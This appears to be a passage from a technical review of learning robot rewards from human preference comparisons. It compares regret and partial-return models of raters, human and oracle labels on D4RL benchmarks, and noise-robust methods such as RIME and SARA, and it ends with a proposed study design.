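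The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two accounts disagree, so the result shows which account is closer to people's judgement on such pairs, but not how often the accounts would disagree in ordinary robot training. A separate check also supports this result. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

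The last model in the table also shows how people departed from regret. Relative to a weight of 1 for partial return, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53, whereas pure regret would require 1 and −1. People thus counted the value of a segment's end state almost fully but subtracted only about half the value of its start state.

In the corridor, this matters for a segment C that starts 9 steps from the goal and ends 7 steps away. Like A, C contains only good moves, but it ends where B does. The next table gives the chance of choosing the first segment in each pair. The last column assumes that the weights fitted to the van data also apply to the corridor.

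| Pair | Partial return | Regret | Partial return plus end value | Weights fitted to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50% | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| C or B | 50% | 98% | 50% | 67% |
| A or C | 50% | 50% | 98% | 64% |

People would usually recognise that C contains better moves than B, but they would favour A over C because A started closer to the goal. The percentages in the last column are less extreme partly because the participants' answers were less predictable than the standard formulas assume.

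Adding a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the models. This may be because the researchers had already excluded many careless participants.

### Did regret lead to better policies?

Knox and colleagues divided the answers into sets of different sizes, fitted a reward function to each set under both assumptions, and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. With sets of about 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With sets of about 181 or more, both models always led to a near-optimal policy, although the regret model's policies still scored slightly higher on all but three of the sets.

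The partial return model did much worse before the researchers collected a second batch of answers solely to help it. With only the first batch of 1,437 answers, it always produced policies worse than moving at random, while the regret model always produced near-optimal ones.

The first batch did not show whether an extra step was good or bad, because the van moved for the same number of steps in both segments of a pair. Adding 2 points to every step would therefore leave the partial return model's predictions for these pairs unchanged, but it would turn a 1-point penalty per step into a 1-point gain, and the van would then score highest by never arriving. The second batch included pairs in which one segment ended the task earlier than the other, which revealed the penalty for a step.

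This problem does not arise when every attempt has the same length, as in many robot benchmarks. The poor result with the first batch is therefore not a good guide to those tasks, and the comparison with the full data is a fairer test of partial return.

Regret is also difficult to calculate in practice, because it requires finding the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues approximated this with 70 policies prepared in advance, for a reward function with only six adjustable weights. The approximation would be harder for a robot arm with continuous movements.

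In simulation, learners did better with answers based on regret than with answers based on partial return, even when each learner correctly modeled how its teacher answered. Across 100 random versions of the delivery task, 30 comparisons led to a near-optimal policy in 83 cases with regret and 73 with partial return. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. If people do judge by regret, experiments that use an oracle based on partial return may underestimate how much a robot can learn from human answers.

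### What happens if the program assumes partial return anyway?

Most programs fit partial returns to human answers, even when people judge by something else. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret, which is how far behavior falls short of optimal. The program then learns the optimal advantage, $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, and treats it as a reward. An action's optimal advantage is zero if no other action is better, and negative otherwise.

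This is because a segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages. A program that models regret-based answers using a sum of rewards therefore fits them best when its "reward" for each step equals that step's advantage. In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the fitted reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

A robot can still learn the right behaviour from these numbers. The highest possible total is 0, and the robot can reach it only by heading straight for the goal. When actions have certain outcomes, the advantage equals the true reward plus the change in $V^*$:

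$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping with the potential that Klassen describes as ideal, so it preserves the best policy and makes learning easier.

But the mistake can be harmful. Comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the zero point of the fitted reward, so all the values could come out 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal would then earn 1.5 points and a step away would lose 0.5, so a robot with no time limit would do better by going back and forth than by reaching the goal, like the bicycle in Klassen's example. The robot could avoid this problem by taking the action with the highest fitted value in each state, because adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change which is highest.

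The fitted reward also depends on the layout of the task. If the owner moves the goal to the other end of the corridor, the learned advantages are still higher for moves toward the old goal. A true reward with a penalty for each step and a bonus at the goal would still apply.

Learning methods can also use the advantage deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes one such method from 2023, contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from preferences and so avoids computing optimal values for each new reward function.

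### Can people foresee the best course of action?

Regret assumes that a person has some idea of how well the robot could do. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a method for training policies from comparisons without a reward model, object that people may not know the best policy in a complicated environment. They assume instead that people can roughly predict what the robot's current policy would do next. In their model, people compare the quantity

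$$R + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q},$$

where $R$ is the discounted reward from all but the last step of a segment of $L$ steps. $\hat{Q}$ is the person's estimate of the reward from the last step onwards if the robot continues with its current policy.

Suppose segment A ends 3 steps from the goal, but behind a door that takes the current policy 20 steps to get through. Segment B ends 7 steps from the goal on an open path, which the robot handles well. If both segments began in the same place and had the same total reward, a person who judges by regret would choose A, while a person who expects the robot to struggle with the door would choose B.

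The van experiment doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because the participants weren't watching a policy whose future behaviour they could learn to predict. It does weaken the objection that people need to know the best policy. Knox and colleagues designed the task so that bad moves were easy to recognise but the best route was hard to work out, and regret still predicted people's answers better than partial return. But in the dog-training experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people's feedback on the same step changed with the dog's earlier behaviour, which suggests that people consider what the current policy usually does.

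The model used by Assmus and colleagues does not correct for the starting position. The weights fitted to the van data suggest that people make about half of this correction. Knox and colleagues tested a similar model that also did not correct for the start, but assumed the best possible behaviour after the segment. It never led to better policies than the regret model did.

The tests of SP3O used a simulated rater instead of people. The program calculated $\hat{Q}$ from what actually happened in the rest of the rollout, so the rater didn't have to predict it. For each pair of segments, the program also drew 50 answers to estimate how strongly the rater preferred one. With rollouts of 1,000 steps and segments of 50 steps, this comes to 4.5 million answers over the 100 policy updates. The results show that the algorithm can use this kind of feedback, but not that people provide it.

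Longer segments would make such a method depend less on people's foresight. At a discount factor of 0.99, an error in $\hat{Q}$ has a weight of 0.96 for a 5-step segment and 0.61 for a 50-step segment. However, people would then make fewer comparisons in the same viewing time.

### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Researchers could get people to answer as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* takes this approach. Knox and colleagues had already suggested it because they were confident that training and interface design could influence people's answers.

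Such training need not tell people what to want. For example, an instructor could ask an owner to judge the robot's decisions and disregard luck, but let the owner decide whether speed matters more than safety. Christiano and colleagues already told people to ignore how an Atari agent had got into its situation, which is close to the correction for the starting position that regret requires.

Fitting a reward function is simpler if people judge segments by partial return, but they would then have to ignore where a segment leads. In the corridor, they would have to call A and B equally good, and their answers would leave out the information the robot needs. Training people to judge by regret would keep this information but make the program's calculation harder.

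An interface could also show people the quantity the oracle computes. But in a real application, no one can calculate that quantity in advance, because it depends on the reward function the robot is supposed to learn.

### Five volunteers and a window

The window-opening study by Cao and colleagues used a display of this kind to show its five volunteers each segment's total reward. Even so, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower total in comparisons like one the researchers show as an example. Cao and colleagues explain that a segment can score well but look clumsy or indirect to a person.

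The volunteers could see from the display which segment the oracle would choose, so failing to notice a difference probably doesn't explain why they sometimes chose the other one. But the researchers had offered the numbers on the display as a tiebreaker for unclear pairs and asked volunteers to avoid ties, so the study can't show how often people would have agreed with the oracle without seeing the numbers.

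Cao and colleagues chose their example to illustrate disagreement and don't report how many comparisons went against the higher total, so the example doesn't show how common disagreement was.

The disagreement may also have causes other than clumsiness. The true reward for this task gives up to 10 points per step, depending on how close the hand is to the handle and how far open the window is. Suppose one segment starts with the window almost open and earns 9 points per step while the arm only wobbles. In another, the arm opens the window from nearly closed, and the reward rises steadily from 1 to 9 points per step. Over 50 steps, the first segment earns 450 points and the second about 250, although the arm achieved more in the second. A person who judged by regret could prefer the second even if they didn't care about elegance.

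### Error or a different criterion?

A person who disagrees with the oracle may thus have made a mistake, be applying the same goal differently, or want something else. In the van experiment, Knox and colleagues had given everyone the same goal, and treating the answers as judgements of regret led to policies that served this goal better. Many apparent errors were therefore useful information about the true reward. If Cao and colleagues' volunteers disliked clumsy movements, they wanted something that the true reward left out.

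Repeating comparisons would help identify slips, because someone who errs at random 10% of the time has only a 0.1% chance of getting the same pair wrong three times in a row. The person could still overlook the same detail each time, so the experimenter should also replay the segments in slow motion and see whether the answer changes.

To test whether people judge by regret or by a different goal, an experimenter could use pairs of attempts that start in the same state and run to the end of the task. If the task involves no chance, Knox and colleagues' formulas for regret and partial return predict the same preference for such pairs. A person who repeatedly prefers the lower-scoring attempt must be overlooking something or valuing something outside the true reward. In the window task, for example, the experimenter could show a smooth opening and a clumsy one that scores slightly higher.

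The experimenter could then add a measure of smoothness to the reward model and check whether the model predicts new answers better. As Cao and colleagues note, no reward function can explain labels flipped at random, so the added measure should improve the predictions if people prefer smoothness but not if they are making random mistakes.

None of these tests shows whether the person's criterion is better than the oracle's. Scoring by the true reward can't show this either, because the true reward is the oracle's criterion. A fairer test would train one policy on the person's answers and another on the oracle's, then show the person both without saying which is which and ask which robot they would rather have.

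## When does a result obtained with an oracle hold for people?

Researchers use oracle experiments to predict whether a method will work with people, how many answers it will need, and which of two methods is better. Methods that do well with an oracle usually also work with human answers, though there are exceptions in both directions. Estimates of the number of answers needed were right to within a factor of about two on the simulated robots tested in 2017. Predictions of which method is better are the least reliable, especially when the two perform similarly.

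### Human and oracle labels for the same recordings

In the best-controlled comparisons, people and an oracle each label pairs of segments from a fixed collection of recorded movements. For each set of labels, a program fits a reward model, uses it to score the whole collection and trains a policy on the scored movements, without letting the robot try anything new. The labels therefore can't influence which movements the raters see, and people can't fall behind the robot's learning, as they did on Atari. But these tests leave out an important part of the learning loop, which is feedback on what the new policy does.

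Most of them use D4RL, a standard set of recordings from simulated robots. Its scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert policy.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared three reward models in *Preference Transformer*. A simple one scores each moment separately, and a recurrent one also takes earlier moments into account. The third, Preference Transformer, takes earlier moments into account and also learns how much weight each moment has in the rater's judgement. The researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves and trained eight policies for each result. The table gives average scores (success rates for the arm tasks).

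| Tasks | Labels | Simple | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Oracle | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Maze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | Oracle | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used about 100 paid crowdworkers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. It combined two reward models, a simple one and a transformer, with three algorithms for training a policy from recordings (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). These are the averages on nine datasets of running, hopping and walking robots, with three runs per dataset.

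| Algorithm | Oracle, simple | Oracle, transformer | Crowd, simple | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 74 | 70 | 73 | 69 |
| CQL | 51 | 52 | 50 | 56 |
| TD3BC | 75 | 63 | 52 | 72 |

The researchers showed the crowdworkers five examples with labels and explanations, and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on pairs labelled by experts. In a trial on a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The results are therefore probably better than an unscreened group of users would achieve.

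### Does success with an oracle carry over?

Results obtained with an oracle also held for people with the most dependable methods. When Yuan and colleagues used IQL, the averages for crowd and oracle labels differed by at most about 4 points on each of three groups of tasks. Preference Transformer's averages also differed by less than 4 points.

Other combinations worked only with the oracle. On one walking dataset, TD3BC with the simple reward model scored 86 with oracle labels and 26 with crowd labels. On a hopping dataset, the simple reward model of Kim and colleagues scored 63 with oracle labels and 12 with human labels, although the labelers knew the task well.

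Failure with an oracle doesn't rule out success with people either. On the Atari game Breakout, Yuan and colleagues trained an agent from recordings, which scored 33.5 points with crowd labels but only 3.0 with oracle labels. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent that learned by playing the game, which did clearly worse with human labels. Which kind of label works better can therefore depend on the set-up.

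The maze results need particular caution. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, left these tasks out because of an error in the simulator. The recordings were made for a goal that changes between attempts, but the simulator always uses the same one. When the researchers corrected this, IQL's score on one maze dataset fell from 62 to 1.5, even though IQL was learning from the true reward.

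Some datasets also can't show a difference between raters, because a method can score well on them with almost any feedback. On one set of walking recordings that includes many expert attempts, all three of Kim and colleagues' reward models scored between 108 and 111, whether the labels came from people or an oracle.

### Does an oracle predict the number of answers?

The evidence still comes mainly from the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, in which a human label was worth between 0.5 and 1 oracle labels on most robot tasks and about 0.6 on Atari. The studies with stored labels compare human and oracle labels at a fixed number of labels, so they can't show how many oracle labels a human label is worth.

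Random errors could explain a ratio of this size. At the error rates people showed on Atari, an answer carries 0.71 to 0.53 bits instead of 1, so a learner would need 1.4 to 1.9 times as many answers to get the same information. This check is rough because learners don't use every bit equally well.

The calculation also assumes that people and the oracle use the same criterion. If they don't, more human answers will only make the learner more certain of the human criterion, and its score on the oracle's criterion may never match the score obtained with the oracle. Using an oracle based on partial return may also overestimate how many answers people need to give, since learners in Knox and colleagues' simulations learned more from answers based on regret.

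More labels don't always help, even when they come from one source. An and colleagues varied the number of labels on a hopping dataset and found that Preference Transformer with IQL learned to stand still when it had 200. A result for a single query count is therefore hard to interpret without results for nearby counts.

### Does an oracle pick the better method?

An and colleagues proposed DPPO, which trains the policy without a reward model to act more like the preferred segments and less like the rejected ones. They compared it with Preference Transformer, whose policy was trained with either IQL or CQL. The scores below are averages over five runs with human labels.

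| Method | Running, hopping and walking | Turning a pen | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer with CQL | 62.2 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Preference Transformer with IQL | 67.8 | 48.0 | 44.1 |
| DPPO | 78.8 | 75.7 | 51.0 |

An and colleagues then repeated the experiment with labels from an oracle. On average, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well as they had with human labels, but the CQL version did much worse. DPPO came first with both kinds of labels, so the oracle results alone would have shown which method was best but overstated how far behind CQL was. They conclude that researchers should not treat human and oracle labels as interchangeable.

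The large drop that An and colleagues saw did not recur when Yuan and colleagues combined a transformer with CQL. Crowd labels were better than oracle labels on all three groups of tasks, but by less than 5 points. Yuan and colleagues also note that CQL sometimes collapses altogether, so its instability may explain part of the earlier drop.

The results of Kim and colleagues allow nine pairwise comparisons of reward models, three in each group of tasks. In eight of the nine, the averages were in the same order with oracle labels as with human labels. The exception was on the hopping and walking tasks, where the recurrent model beat the transformer with oracle labels but lost to it with human ones.

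That reversal depends on one hopping dataset. On it, the recurrent model scored 86 with oracle labels and 39 with human labels, while the transformer scored 39 and 69. Without this dataset, the transformer leads with both kinds of labels. The swing is about three standard errors, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to have caused it. But all eight runs used the same 100 labelled pairs, so a few unusual labels could have caused it.

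The oracle was less reliable in the work of Yuan and colleagues. They compared the simple reward model with the transformer using three algorithms on three groups of tasks, and the order was the same with oracle and crowd labels in only five of the nine comparisons. In the other four, the simple model was ahead with oracle labels and the transformer with crowd labels. Three of these reversals ended in a lead of about 2 points or less, which could easily be chance. In the fourth, with TD3BC on the running, hopping and walking tasks, the simple model went from 11 points ahead with oracle labels to 20 points behind with crowd labels.

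The reversals all favoured the transformer, plausibly because an oracle that adds up the reward at each moment judges exactly as the simple model assumes. People may instead give extra weight to a fall, or judge a movement by what happened before it, and only the more complex models can represent this. The oracle would then make the simple model look better than it would with people. On the hopping and walking tasks of Kim and colleagues, the transformer led the simple model by half a point with oracle labels and by 21 points with human ones.

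Rankings can also change when the labels stay the same. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* tested DPPO and the IQL version of Preference Transformer on six datasets that An and colleagues had also used. The human labels came from the same collections, though An and colleagues used only some of them for one dataset. Across the six datasets, DPPO averaged 73.6 and Preference Transformer 61.5 in An and colleagues' results, but 69.5 and 76.8 in the later study. Differences in software and settings can therefore reverse a lead of 12 points, and a study that changes these along with the source of labels doesn't show which change mattered.

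These results also depend on the judgements of very few people. All three studies that used researchers as raters used labels from Kim and colleagues, and An and colleagues added their own for the remaining tasks. Repeating the training five or eight times on such labels shows how much the training varies, but not how much the result would change with another rater.

### Do methods that resist simulated errors resist human ones?

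Cheng and colleagues designed RIME, which filters out answers that the reward model finds implausible, for an oracle that reverses correct answers at random. RIME sets its threshold from the answers it currently trusts. Suppose the penalty on these is never above 0.3. The model then gave each of them a probability of at least $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%. The opposite answer would have had a probability of at most 26%, and so a penalty of at least

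$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-0.3}\right) = 1.35.$$

RIME discards answers whose penalty exceeds this threshold plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks during training. If the penalty also exceeds a second, fixed threshold, RIME reverses the answer and uses it instead of discarding it.

This rule could also remove a sincere preference. Suppose the reward model favours speed and assigns an 80% probability to the rater choosing the faster of two robots. If the rater chooses the slower, steadier one, the penalty is 1.61, and RIME ignores the answer unless the margin is large enough to keep it. A rater who cares about steadiness may therefore have trouble conveying that preference. Cheng and colleagues describe RIME as more suitable for non-expert humans, but their main tests on six robot tasks use an oracle that reverses answers.

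*Similarity as Reward Alignment* reverses some real human labels at random to add errors. Its method, SARA, splits up the pairs, learns what the preferred segments have in common, and rewards the robot for behavior that resembles them. The results below are the published scores averaged over the six datasets.

| Labels reversed | SARA | Preference Transformer | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 76.8 | 69.5 |
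| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 51.7 |

SARA's advantage is clearly larger when 20% or more of the labels are reversed. With the labels as people gave them, SARA is only a point ahead of Preference Transformer and wins on three of the six datasets. The study reports a statistically significant advantage across 24 results, but 18 of these involve artificial errors. Those 18 show that SARA still works well when labels are reversed at random, which is useful if human errors are also random.

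The reported 73% drop for DPPO, an existing method, comes from a single dataset, where DPPO scored 108 with the original labels, 29 with 20% of them reversed and 55 with 40% reversed. Reversing more labels shouldn't raise the score, so chance probably contributed to the drop.

SARA also overlooks unusual answers. It placed some segments that raters had preferred, but that earned little true reward, far from the other preferred segments. These preferences may not be mistakes, although the study presents the result as robustness to poor labels. A rater who compares two bad attempts has to prefer one or call them equal, so a preferred segment can still earn little reward. The rater may also have liked something that the true reward leaves out.

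### What happens when the model of the rater is wrong?

A small error in a robot's model of how people behave can lead it to learn a seriously wrong reward, but does not always do so. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it is possible to construct small biases in human behaviour that make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also identify conditions they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They check these results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

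The Bradley-Terry model illustrates both cases. If a rater picks A over B 99% of the time, the inferred gap between the total rewards of A and B is 4.6, and at 99.99% it is 9.2. The gap doubles although only about one answer in 100 differs, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. A similar difference hardly matters for close pairs, where going from 60% to 61% changes the gap by 0.04. A learner that draws strong conclusions from near-unanimous answers is therefore more sensitive to a wrong error model.

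*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm done by irrational behaviour with the harm done by modelling it wrongly. A robot had to infer rewards from the actions of simulated people with various types of irrationality. Its performance varied fairly little between types when it was given the correct one, but was much worse when it assumed the usual model, in which people are exponentially more likely to choose better options.

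A person who plans only a few steps ahead, for example, may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the distant reward isn't worth much more. More observations of this person would only strengthen the mistake.

An oracle test hides this danger if the oracle and the learner use the same model, however much random error the oracle adds.

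### Oracles that learn from people

An experimenter can fit an oracle to people's answers instead of inventing its errors. For example, an oracle could use the weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to people's judgements of the delivery van, though another task may need different weights.

DPPO uses another kind of fitted oracle. An and colleagues train a network on 100 to 500 human labels to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then use it to label more pairs. At first, the network could predict a strong preference between two segments that overlapped almost completely, which no person could have told apart. They added a penalty that pulls the prediction for such pairs towards 50%. A fitted oracle can thus match the labels it was trained on and still label new pairs differently from a person.

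A single oracle fitted to everybody's answers can also misrepresent the individual raters. If half the raters always choose the faster robot and the other half the smoother one, the fitted oracle will choose at random whenever one robot is faster and the other is smoother. Yet each rater would be consistent, and a robot could learn well from any one of them.

Vision-language models can judge videos without a formula for the true reward, so they could serve as raters where an ordinary oracle is impossible. One such model ranked Jangir and colleagues' six robot policies in the same order as people did, so it can evidently tell apart clearly different policies. But training a robot requires judging individual segments. If the more successful policies also happened to move more smoothly, a model that ignored smoothness could rank all six correctly and still be unable to teach a robot to move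 smoothly.

A better test would compare how often the model agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other on the same pairs. A model that agrees with a person 75% of the time does poorly if two people agree 95% of the time, but does about as well as a second person if two people also agree only 75% of the time.

### A better test

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two methods learns better from people who teach a simulated robot to walk. The study could begin with a pilot in which 20 people each compare 60 pairs of segments, including some pairs that appear twice. The repeated pairs show how much of the disagreement with the true reward is random. The researcher then fits an oracle of the form

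$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{1-\lambda}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(c_A - c_B)\right)},$$

$$c = \text{partial return} + w_{\text{end}}V^*(\text{end}) - w_{\text{start}}V^*(\text{start}).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of careless answers and $\beta$ is the rater's sensitivity to differences. The oracle uses partial return when both weights are 0 and regret when both are 1. The researcher can estimate $V^*$ from a policy trained on the true reward. The researcher should test the fit on people whose answers were not used to produce it. If raters want different things, each type of rater needs its own oracle.

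Next, the researcher trains both methods with several oracles. Some judge by partial return, some by regret and some by the fitted weights, while others also factor in something that the true reward omits, such as smoothness. The researcher tests each oracle with no errors, at the fitted error rate and at twice that rate. If the methods use ratings, the oracles should also differ in how steeply their ratings rise near good performance. A method that does better with every oracle is a good candidate for working with people. If the better method changes with the oracle, the researcher knows which aspect of human judgement to study.

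The human runs come next, with raters who did not design either method. Each person teaches the robot once with each method, in random order. The number of queries, the clip length and the rule for asking should be the same for both, and the oracle runs should follow the same schedule as the human ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points between the methods, the study needs roughly

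$$n = 7.8\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

raters, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference from person to person. If $s$ is 15 points, it takes 18 people to detect a difference of 10 points and about 70 to detect a difference of 5. Training several policies on one person's answers makes that person's result more precise, but it doesn't replace another rater. With 700 comparisons per method, at three to five seconds each, 18 people would spend 21 to 35 hours in total.

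Finally, the score should not come from the reward function the oracle used. Yuan and colleagues came close to this in their driving tests, where the oracle used a reward with eight components but the score was the share of successful drives. On a left turn, the car succeeded 70% of the time with crowd labels and 52% with oracle labels. For the walking robot, the researcher could count falls and measure the distance covered. Each rater should also see both finished robots, without knowing which method produced which, and choose one. Kim and colleagues ran such a blind comparison but judged it themselves. A second group, who had taught neither robot, could make the same choice to show whether a robot that satisfies its teacher also satisfies other people.
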